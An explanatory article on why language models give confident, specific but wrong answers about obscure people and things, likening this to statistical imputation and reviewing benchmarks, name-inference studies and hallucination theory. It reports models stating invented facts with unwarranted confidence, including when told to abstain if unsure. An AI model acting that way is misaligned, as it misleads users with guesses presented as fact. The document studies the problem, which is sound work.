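# How language models fill in facts about rarely documented people and things

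## What does it mean to say that a model imputes an answer?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, an enormous body of text taken largely from the web, and it learns many facts in the process. For example, a trained model can give Marie Curie's birthplace without looking it up. But the corpus barely mentions most people, villages, firms and books. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of existing research, reports that models often give fluent, specific and wrong answers when asked about such subjects.

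In statistics, imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimate. Statisticians have spent decades studying how it affects the conclusions people later draw. The question here is to what extent a language model is imputing when it answers a question about an obscure person.

### A table with mostly empty cells

Imagine all the world's facts in one table, with a row for each entity (a person, organisation, place, work or event) and a column for each attribute. A corner of it might look like this, with a question mark for each missing value:

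| Entity | Occupation | Birthplace | Year of birth | Spouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marie Curie | physicist, chemist | Warsaw | 1867 | Pierre Curie |
| Someone in a small town | land surveyor | ? | ? | ? |

Wikidata, the free database of structured facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, is probably the nearest thing to such a table. When Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2024) drew on it for *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, it had 103,305,143 entities and 11,007 properties, which makes more than a trillion cells. Most of those cells make no sense, such as the one for a river's spouse, but many of the rest are empty too. In August 2026, Kronk (2026) downloaded about 6.5 million entries for human beings for *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*. Some 64% of them had no birthplace statement, only 38% gave a citizenship,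 and 1.2% gave an ethnicity. Google found that 71% of the people in Freebase, an earlier database of the same kind, had no known place of birth, according to *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016). *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) stresses that such databases hold only a subset of the true statements about their subjects, so a blank means "not recorded" rather than "none". These figures cover only people who have an entry, and the surveyor very likely doesn't have one.

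A language model contains a very large set of numbers, its weights, rather than a table. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit the corpus. For any one cell, the answers to four questions can differ: whether a true value exists, whether Wikidata records it, whether the corpus states it, and whether the weights retain it. A cell is empty for the model when training left nothing in the weights from which the model could produce that value. A blank in Wikidata is only a hint of this, since a local newspaper in the corpus may give a birthplace that no volunteer has entered.

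A language model has a likely next word for every unfinished sentence, so it can complete "The surveyor was born in" even if the surveyor's birthplace was missing from its training data. A database query would return no value if the cell for the birthplace were empty.

### Measuring how little the corpus contains

Most entities are sparse, meaning that they appear rarely or never in the training data. Mentions are uneven even among countries, a small and well-known group. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and found that a few, such as the United States and France, appear very often and the vast majority far less often.

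Counting mentions is the direct way to measure sparsity. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the documents that contain both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. Models answered more accurately when that count was higher, and the paper presents evidence that the link is causal.

Mentions are hard to count because different things share a name. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "Jesus", which in Wikidata may be a 1979 film, a 1999 television film or the central figure of Christianity. One thing can also have several names, so *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps two counts, one of all the mentions that software can link to an entity and one of the mentions under a particular name. *LMEnt* (2025) supplies an index that retrieves every passage about a given entity from a corpus built on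 English Wikipedia, including passages that refer to it without naming it. But a famous actor's row may be full except for one cell, an attribute that nobody wrote about, and a count of the actor's mentions will not reveal that gap. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) comes closer to measuring how well a particular fact is documented by counting the sentences that probably state it.

The count of an entity's linked mentions in a corpus is least reliable when it is zero. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* excluded every entity with no linked mentions from its analysis, partly because a zero can mean either that the corpus never mentions the entity or that the linking software missed the mentions. Imputation is most plausible for these entities.

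Many researchers estimate how well documented an entity is with a stand-in that needs no access to the corpus. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying popularity. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that PopQA's popularity score is based on Wikipedia page views. Another common measure is the number of statements an entity has in Wikidata. Researchers have not agreed on how many statements make an entity well documented, so each team sets its own threshold. In *TailNLG* (2026), Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues took 20,000 entities of each kind and looked for the number of statements that would put an entity in the top 20%, which together hold 80% of all statements. They counted entities below that number as long-tail, which includes the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel but not London.

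Page views and Wikidata statement counts seem to be good enough stand-ins for sorting entities into broad bands, but they can't show whether a given model learned one particular person's birthplace. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that each of 22 models assigns to an entity's bare name. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across models. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a much weaker correlation, 0.335, between page views and actual mentions. The sample may partly explain this, since it covered 200,000 Wikipedia articles and contained the name of the sports broadcaster ESPN only once. The same score can also correspond to different amounts of knowledge in different models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three bands by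 their number of Wikidata statements. The share of known facts that GPT-5.4 produced rose from 24% in the lowest band to 39% in the highest, while Llama 4 Scout stayed between 6% and 8% in all three.

### Three ways to fill a cell

In single imputation, the statistician replaces each missing value with one estimate and then treats that estimate as an observed value. Multiple imputation replaces each missing value with several plausible ones, whose spread shows how uncertain the value is. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) describes many ways to make the single estimate, and three of them are relevant to language models.

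The crudest method is to fill each blank with the most common value in its column, which statisticians call the mode. If more people in the table were born in India than in any other country, every blank birthplace becomes India, whatever the rest of the row contains.

Regression imputation predicts a missing value from the rest of the row. To fill in missing birthplaces, a statistician takes the cases where the birthplace is recorded, fits a rule that predicts it from other attributes such as name, language and occupation, and applies the rule to the cases where it is missing. If the only inputs are the groups a person belongs to, the best single prediction is the most common value among people with that combination of groups.

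Hot-deck imputation borrows a value from a similar case. The case that has the value is the donor and the case that lacks it is the recipient. The donor may be the closest match available, or a random pick from a pool of similar cases. (The name goes back to punched cards: the deck was "hot" because the machine was still processing it.)

### One hundred surveyors

Suppose that 100 land surveyors share a name type, meaning that their names suggest the same origin. The training corpus mentions none of them. Seventy were born in country A, 20 in country B and 10 in country C. Someone gives a model the name and occupation of one of these people and asks where that person was born.

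Suppose also that the corpus describes many other surveyors with such names, and that they come from A, B and C in the same proportions. (Undocumented people may well differ from documented ones, but this example ignores that for simplicity.) The 70/20/10 split is then the demographic prior for this group. A demographic prior is the distribution of an attribute among people who share traits such as name type, nationality, gender or occupation. Things such as villages and novels also have priors, where the group is other items of the same kind.

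The three methods fill the 100 blanks differently. The most common birthplace in the whole table could be any country, and using it would give a surveyor and a samba singer the same answer. The most common birthplace within the group is A, so using that would fill all 100 blanks with A. A regression rule based on name type and occupation also gives everyone the same answer, because those inputs are the same in all 100 rows. A random hot deck would fill in some Bs and Cs, but for people chosen by chance.

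When a model has learned nothing about this surveyor and answers "A" from the group's prior, the answer is a fill-in. When the answer rests on a fact the model learned about this particular person, it is recall. Either can be true or false. "A" is a correct fill-in for 70 of the 100 surveyors, while a model that learned a wrong birthplace from a web page will recall a falsehood. The model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. A plain accuracy score counts abstaining the same as being wrong, so *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a benchmark of questions about well-known and little-known entities, scores wrong answers and missing answers separately. On the 100 surveyors, a model that always abstains gets none right and none wrong, while one that always answers "A" gets 70 right and 30 wrong.

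A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If "A" is correct for 70% of this group, a model that always answers "A" with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated on it. At 95% confidence, the model would be overconfident by 25 percentage points. If it states no confidence and answers "A" in the same tone as it gives "Warsaw" for Marie Curie's birthplace, a reader will probably take the answer as close to certain.

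### The thesis and its two rivals

The thesis to test is that a confident "A" is single imputation from a demographic prior. In the earlier *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) compares answering to imputation when part of a model's context is missing.

The thesis makes two claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that the value comes from the group. If "A" does come from the group, it should stay the same when the questioner swaps in another surveyor with the same type of name, and it should change when the name type changes. The second claim is that the answer leaves out the uncertainty, with nothing to indicate that 30 in every 100 such people come from somewhere else. A model that replied "probably A, going by the name" would fit the first claim but contradict the second. The thesis is about what the answer depends on, so it doesn't require the network to contain anything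 like a table or to detect a gap before filling it.

A model that answers confidently about a sparse entity may have confused it with another entity rather than imputed the answer. In an experiment by van Buuren, GPT-4o mini had to expand the abbreviation AFC in a question about American football, without the passage that made the topic clear. It answered "Asian Football Confederation", which is a real organization but the wrong one for the question. Something similar would happen if one of the 100 surveyors had a famous namesake and the model gave the namesake's birthplace. Namesakes often come from the same part of the world, so that birthplace could easily be A. The line between confusion and imputation is a little blurry, because a hot deck that uses the closest match also copies from one individual. But the two explanations differ when a surveyor's name is typical of the group and has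 no famous bearer. Imputation from the prior would still give A, whereas confusion would require someone to copy from, and there is no obvious candidate.

The other rival explanation is that the model learned the fact but failed to retrieve it. Badhe and colleagues describe one way this could happen: common settings for generating text discard the least likely next words at each step, and the right word for a rare fact may be among them. In that case the value isn't missing, and a better prompt or a different setting might produce the true birthplace, whereas no prompt can recover a fact that the corpus never contained. When retrieval fails, the model still has to answer, and the answer may well be "A", so this account disputes whether the value was missing more than where the substitute came from. It can't explain the answers about the 100 surveyors, because in the example the corpus never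 mentions them. It could explain an answer about a real person whom the training text mentions two or three times.

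## What do models do when asked about someone or something they barely know?

The thesis depends on how often models answer when they lack a fact, since a model that always abstained in those cases would never fill one in. One way to measure this is to ask about things that don't exist. No training corpus contains facts about them, so a model can't have recalled any specific answer it gives.

### Questions about things that don't exist

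In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 names for a test of this kind. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are entities, mostly events such as festivals, elections and natural disasters.

The invented names combine pieces of real ones. Within each category, software looked for short phrases that appear in many names, such as "Methods in" among conferences and "Battle for" among historical events. It then attached a rarer phrase from another name in the same category, which produced "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner". To invent terms, it replaced half the words of a real term with words from other terms, or with blends of two words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", whose first word combines "enteric" and "macromolecule".

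Recombination sometimes produces the name of a real thing. Jung and Gonen therefore searched for every name, in four styles of capitalization, in Dolma, a public corpus of 3.4 billion documents, and removed any name that had a match. A few names of real things probably remained, since a web search on a subset of the names flagged 4.6% as existing. Removing those did not change the findings.

The study tested 23 models, six of them on the full set and the rest on smaller samples. Some questions asked whether the thing exists ("Is there anything called X?"). Others assumed it exists and asked what X refers to, when it was first introduced or where it took place. Another model judged whether the tested model had abstained, and any response that wasn't an abstention counted as a hallucination. The table gives the percentage of responses counted as hallucinations for five models on a sample of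 the invented entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | When? | Where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4 | 16 | 12 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 31 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |

The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. GPT-OSS 20B almost never said that an invented thing existed when asked directly, but it gave a location 80% of the time when the question assumed there was one. People rarely ask whether someone exists before asking where that person was born, so the columns on the right are closer to ordinary use.

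Newer and larger models were not reliably better at abstaining. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four types of question about entities. Llama 3.3 70B gave a location 36% of the time, compared with 4% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But a low figure in the table may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain, since Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B also abstained relatively often on well-known real things. The models did not have web search. Jung and Gonen note that a search often helps a chatbot abstain, because an invented name returns no matches.

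PhantomBench measures whether a model answers, not where the answer comes from, but some of the responses hint at the source. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster". An American town is a typical location for an accident involving an American airline, so the model may have filled in a likely place. Other responses look more like confusion. A model might answer a question about "deathinducing excitation" by explaining the real death-inducing signaling complex, without mentioning the switch. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstentions and found that even among these, 11 included false or invented claims about related things.

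To see whether the results also hold for obscure real things, the researchers asked the same questions about real names. They called a name rare if it had at most 15 matches in Dolma and common if it had at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, type of question and type of name, abstention rates for invented names correlated strongly with those for rare names (0.78) and weakly with those for common names (0.31). So a model that readily answers questions about invented festivals probably does the same for obscure real ones. The correlation only measures how often models answer, and some of their answers about rare things may be recalled rather than made up.

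None of the invented entities is a person. Jung and Gonen took some of their raw material from PopQA but removed the names of people from it, so applying their results to the 100 surveyors is an extrapolation. The rate for people could be higher or lower. "Battle for Wagner" sounds slightly off, which may help a model reject it, while a made-up personal name sounds like any other name. But developers may have trained their models to be more careful about private individuals.

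### Questions a model can't answer correctly

A question about a surveyor's birthplace has a true answer, unlike one about an invented festival's location. The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses questions that have true answers. Software wrote its 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. Models answer without search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

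A grading model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Two scores follow from these counts:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer and counts an abstention as zero. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

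For example, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39 of every 100 questions right in the original test. Its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49 of the other 61 wrongly, and its index was around −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered only about 22 wrongly, and its index was about −6. Wrong answers made up a little over half of the answers GPT-5 gave, rather than 81%, because the hallucination rate is a share of only the questions a model didn't get right.

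Some of the most accurate models have also been among those that guessed most often. In the original test, Grok 4 matched GPT-5's accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus was an exception, with 36% accuracy, one of the lowest hallucination rates and the highest index score, 4.8. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its models' lower hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions mainly to accuracy.

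The split was still there in the spring of 2026, when no model was in the top three for both accuracy and low hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate at 17%. A June blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quotes Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate for GPT-5.5 as 86%. This means GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to about six of every seven questions it didn't get right, despite being told to abstain when unsure.

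In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the new version in mid-November, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model can evidently be fairly accurate without guessing much, which breaks the earlier pattern. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%, among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. That works out to no more than two or three wrong answers per 100 questions.

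These questions are more about expert details, such as the heating value of coal coke, than about obscure people. They test how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but a model that rarely guesses at technical details may still guess about an obscure person.

### Answers that fit the name

The thesis also requires that the content of a guess come from the group. The oldest evidence of this kind concerns BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that predicts missing words in a sentence. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) examined BERT's answers on LAMA, a benchmark of sentences with one word missing, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". BERT correctly answered "French" for Marais, a French actor, but it answered "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi and "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez, who were also French-speaking actors. The correct answer was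 the same for all three, but BERT's answer changed with the type of name.

Poerner and colleagues then measured how much of BERT's score depended on helpful names. They first deleted every question whose answer appeared in the name itself, such as the one about who makes the Apple Watch. They then looked for names that give the answer away less directly. For the question about Jean Marais's native language, they asked BERT in which language "Jean" is a common name, and did the same for "Marais". If French was among its top three answers for either name, they deleted the question. They called the remaining questions LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

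BERT's score fell from 29.2 on the original questions to 20.2 on LAMA-UHN, which deletes some of them. Poerner and colleagues also tested a variant of BERT that received an entity vector in place of each name. The vector is a list of numbers that summarizes how the entity appears in Wikipedia's text and links. If the remaining questions were simply harder, this variant's score should have dropped by a similar amount, but it fell only from 29.1 to 28.2. The deleted questions were therefore easier mainly for a model that could read the names.

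Most of BERT's drop came from questions in which the name contains the answer, which have nothing to do with demographic priors. Deleting those questions lowered the score from 29.2 to 22.3, and the filter for personal names lowered it by only another 2.1 points. But the 2.1 points understate the effect on questions about people, because the score averages over many kinds of question and Poerner and colleagues applied the personal-name filter to only seven of them, such as birthplace and nationality. The filter deleted 56% of the nationality questions.

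Current models can infer much more from a name than BERT could. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) asked models to classify American voters by race and compared the answers with the race voters had reported when they registered. The Florida sample contained 2,500 voters from each of four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian), so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 82.8% of the time from the full name alone, and adding the voter's county raised this by one percentage point.

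Some voter files are public, so the models might have recalled individual voters. Dasanaike tested this with artificial names that appear in no voter file and with people who registered after the models' training data ended. The models were still accurate in both cases. This is strong evidence that models can infer someone's group from their name without having learned anything about that person.

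The errors also follow the pattern that imputation predicts. Where groups share naming customs, models tended to choose the largest group too often. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 mini labeled 91% of a racially balanced sample as White when it used a lot of reasoning, and was right only 33% of the time, compared with 73% with reasoning switched off. In Lebanon, where Dasanaike asked for religious sect, Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly classified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 34% of Greek Catholics, whose names are not.

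There is also a little evidence for the second claim, that the answer leaves out the uncertainty. Dasanaike compared the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to its classifications in Florida with how often they were right. The model was overconfident, with an average gap of 16 percentage points.

Predicting nationality is closer to the case of the surveyors' birthplaces. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini names from 99 nationalities, and it chose the right nationality 75.9% of the time. The best conventional classifier, trained on about 60,000 names from the same dataset, reached only 48.1%. A name alone rarely separates an Argentine from a Uruguayan, so a lead that large makes it plausible that GPT-4.1 mini had learned about some of these people and was recalling their nationalities. Inoshita attributes the lead to general knowledge about names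 and cultures, which probably explains part of it.

GPT-4.1 mini called a Welsh Jordan Williams American, a Guatemalan José Manuel Hernández Mexican and a Kenyan Santokh Singh Matharu Indian. "American" is probably the best single guess for someone called Jordan Williams, but it is wrong for the Welsh one, just as "A" is wrong for 30 of the 100 surveyors. Of the 1,831 names that GPT-4.1 mini got wrong, it placed only 788, or 43%, in the right region of the world.

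Models can also guess a person's nationality from namesakes. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) has the model list famous people with the same or a very similar name, then takes the most common nationality among them as the answer. This raised accuracy to 81.7% on the same kind of task. In statistical terms, the method is hot-deck imputation with several donors. It is harder to tell whether a model relied on what is typical of a group or borrowed from namesakes, because both methods will often produce the same country. If the person is at all famous, the list may also include them, and the model would then be recalling their nationality rather than inferring it.

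All of these name studies since BERT are limited because the researchers asked for a guess based on the name. The studies show that models have detailed demographic priors and can use them on request. But a user who asks where a particular surveyor was born is requesting a fact, and the model could respond differently.

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model relied on a name's associations instead of a fact stated in the prompt. The prompt said that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, then asked who lives in Russia. Mistral-7B-v0.2, a small older model, replied that Li Wei does not live in Russia because the name is Chinese, and concluded that neither of them does. This is a single response, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

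The language of a question could also work as a cue, like a name. In their main experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues asked 14 models for the country of various cities, artists, politicians and other entities, in 13 languages. Models did better when the question was in a language of the country in the answer. Llama-3-8B, for example, got 5% of these questions wrong, against 26% of the others. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a model may store a fact in one language and fail to retrieve it in another, which would support the retrieval explanation. But a model that knew nothing about a Saudi artist could get the country right in Arabic by guessing a country where people speak Arabic, so the error rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

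### The pull of famous names

A model may also give an answer because the answer is famous, whether or not it is typical of the group. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* includes multiple-choice questions where the correct option was always "None of the above". The other options were one well-known name and two obscure ones, all wrong. Overall, 22 open models, all fairly small, chose "None of the above" only 11% of the time and the well-known name 34% of the time.

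The famous name had only a modest lead over the two obscure names, which must have received the remaining 55%, or about 27% each. The bigger effect is that models avoided "None of the above", which random guessing would have picked 25% of the time. Individual models varied widely. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose "None of the above" 69% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3%.

Fame also had little effect on accuracy when a correct name was among the options. On the same set, Llama-3-8B got 44.9% of the questions right when the wrong options were chosen at random, and 45.5% when they were the most famous names available. This may be because a very famous name often has little to do with the question, which makes it easy to rule out. A preference for famous names seems to cause fewer wrong answers than a tendency to answer every question.

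### One researcher's biography

The experiments so far use invented things, requests for guesses or fixed options. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) is closer to ordinary use. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, gave models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the results against his own life. He knows of no one else with his name, so a model is unlikely to have confused him with a namesake.

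Monperrus listed the errors by topic. The table instead sorts some of them by where the wrong value might have come from. A value is "typical" if it would suit many French computer scientists of his generation, and "borrowed" if it belongs to someone else in his field. These labels are judgments, because nobody has measured how common these values are among his peers.

| Attribute | True value | Wrong value | Possible origin |
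| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year of birth | 1981 | 1978 | typical |
| University of PhD | Rennes 1 | Bordeaux | typical |
| Topic of PhD | model-driven software engineering | program analysis | typical |
| Position after PhD | TU Darmstadt | Inria, the French computing institute | typical |
| PhD supervisor | Jean-Marc Jézéquel | Mireille Ducassé | borrowed |
| Software he wrote | Astor, among others | RepairThemAll, by his former students | borrowed |
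| Position after PhD | TU Darmstadt | McGill University | unexplained |
| Personal interests | many, but not photography | photography | unexplained |

The typical values best fit the thesis. They are specific and wrong, but they wouldn't surprise a reader who didn't know him. In several cases, different models also made the same mistake. For example, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-OSS 20B all gave him a European Research Council grant that he never received. Similar learned priors could explain these shared errors, but so could a misleading web page that all the models learned from.

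He finished his PhD in 2008, but three models gave 2007 and two gave 2009. French computer scientists have been earning doctorates for decades, so a guess based only on his nationality and occupation would usually miss by more than a year. The models had probably learned something about his career, such as when he began to publish, and the wrong years may be estimates from that. In terms of the empty table, this would be regression imputation from the rest of his row. The wrong years could also come from an imprecise memory of the correct one.

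Some errors don't fit any of the labels in the table. DeepSeek R1 listed the University of Rennes as his workplace after his PhD, and GPT-4 listed it as the place where he took his master's degree. He did his doctorate there, so these models may have recalled the right university but confused what he did there. Grok 3 credited him with a tool called "AstOrGen", a garbled version of Astor, which he did write. These errors suggest imperfect recall more than imputation.

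One person is enough to show that current training methods can produce all of these kinds of error, even about someone with no namesake, but not to show how common each kind is. Monperrus used a single prompt, and because academics publish, he is far better documented than a small-town surveyor. Models should therefore recall facts about him more easily and fill them in less often.

Of the 33 models in his results, 13 made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so models don't always fill the gaps in a little-known person's biography. But the number of errors also depends on how much a model writes. GPT-5 nano gave the shortest response and made no errors, while GPT-OSS 20B wrote about eight times as much and made at least ten. GPT-5, which also made no errors, recommended that the reader check other sources for accurate and current information.

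## Why does training lead to one confident guess?

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the text of the corpus, and post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant that answers questions. When the surveyor's name is unfamiliar, the pretraining objective favors spreading probability over countries A, B and C, so something else must make the model confidently answer "A".

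### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows in the corpus. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty, which is called cross-entropy.

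Take the documented surveyors who share the 100 surveyors' name type, of whom 70% come from A, 20% from B and 10% from C. Suppose the model can't tell them apart, and gives the three countries probabilities a, b and c. Its average penalty on their birthplaces is

−(0.7 ln a + 0.2 ln b + 0.1 ln c)

| Probabilities for A, B and C | Average penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | infinite |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.40 |
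| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.80 |

The penalty is lowest at 70/20/10, the group's own proportions. Being nearly certain of "A" brings a higher penalty than treating the three countries as equally likely, because the penalty is so large in the 30% of cases from elsewhere.

More generally, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the distribution of the attribute given all the information the model has about the entity. If the model has also learned where a surveyor studied, the best distribution over birth countries is narrower, and if it has memorized the surveyor's birthplace, nearly all the probability should be on one country.

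This argument has a gap, because a large model can memorize the documented surveyors one by one. That pushes the penalty on them below 0.80, and we can then infer little from the penalty on the training text about what the model should do with a new name. In the experiments with synthetic facts in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models first learned the overall statistics, then stopped improving for a while, and only then learned facts about individuals. This supports the idea that models learn group distributions first. But hallucinations appeared at the same time as the individual facts, so a model that has memorized many people may not return exactly to 70/20/10 for a stranger. That split is best seen as what ideal pretraining would produce.

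### From three probabilities to one answer

To produce text, the software has to pick a token. If it always picks the most likely one, it works like regression imputation and gets 70 of the 100 surveyors right. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it works like a random hot deck and gets only about 54 right (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54).

Many systems use a setting in between, called temperature, which sharpens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so 70/20/10 becomes roughly 91/7/2. With all of these settings, the user sees one country but not the probabilities.

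The model could still write "probably A", but its training text contains few such hedges, because people usually write down a surveyor's birthplace only when they know it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true continuation exists, but the writer is also unlikely to go on to admit having no idea, since such retractions are rare in training text. A base model therefore learns an assured tone along with the group's proportions.

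### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Arbitrary facts are those that no rule determines, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They contrast these with systematic facts, such as those of arithmetic, which a model can work out from the rules.

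Counting the facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how likely the next fact is to be new. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose someone collects 100 birthday notices at random, and 20 of them concern people who appear in no other notice. If any one of those 20 had arrived last, its subject would have been new to the collection. The chance that the 101st notice concerns a new person is therefore also about 20%. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

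The number of birthdays that a model has seen only once in training can be used to estimate how often it will encounter birthdays it has never seen. It could memorize the ones it has seen once, so it won't necessarily get those wrong. When it has never seen a person's birthday, a calibrated model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong.

The original result covered only text that a model generates without a prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to questions and to the answer "I don't know". They define the singleton rate, s, as the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

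error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration.

For example, suppose a base model learns from 100 million question-and-answer pairs about birthdays, and 20% of the pairs concern people who appear only once. E is 364, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. The third is about 1.5 points. If δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get close to this limit, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example. With only 10,000 pairs, the third term is about 90 points, so the bound is negative and sets no minimum error rate.

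The proof uses the model to classify answers as valid or invalid. An answer is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. Half of the answers in the test are valid and half are random errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when it generates answers is at least about twice its error rate when it classifies them on this test. If the training data gives no clue to which birthdays are true, the model misclassifies about half of the answers, so almost every birthday it generates is wrong. Generating a birthday is harder than classifying one because the model has to avoid all 364 wrong dates.

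The bound depends on δ being small. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers it rates above 1/E and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. If δ is not zero, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce cross-entropy, so pretraining tends to shrink δ. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which even a model that rates every answer as equally likely would satisfy.

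A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly miscalibrated because the corpus usually gives an answer. So the theorem doesn't prove that assistants must make things up, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

### Birthdays and birthplaces

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Real conditions are messier, which would probably add errors. But the theorem also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely to be correct, independently of the answers to other questions. This fits birthdays but rules out demographic priors. With only three possible countries, E is 2 and the second term is 1, so the bound is uninformative for the surveyors' birthplaces.

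The cross-entropy argument applies to both cases. A model that picks the most likely answer is right about once in 365 tries when asked for an unknown birthday, and 70% of the time when asked for an unknown surveyor's birthplace. The better the group predicts the attribute, the more often the guess is correct and the harder it is to notice that it is a guess. BERT's answer of "French" for Jean Marais's native language could be an example.

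Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in the autumn. When an attribute follows hardly any pattern, as with birthdays, repeated attempts give different answers. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. ChatGPT replied "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two also gave titles about learning algorithms. All three titles were wrong but typical of someone in his field, which was enough to predict the topic but not the exact words.

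Models have often invented titles of research articles. Kalai and Vempala's theory gives no statistical reason for this, because they expect most references to articles to appear several times in the corpus, on authors' websites and in indexes if nowhere else. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which would mean that a model can lose even facts that its corpus repeats.

### Testing the link in small models

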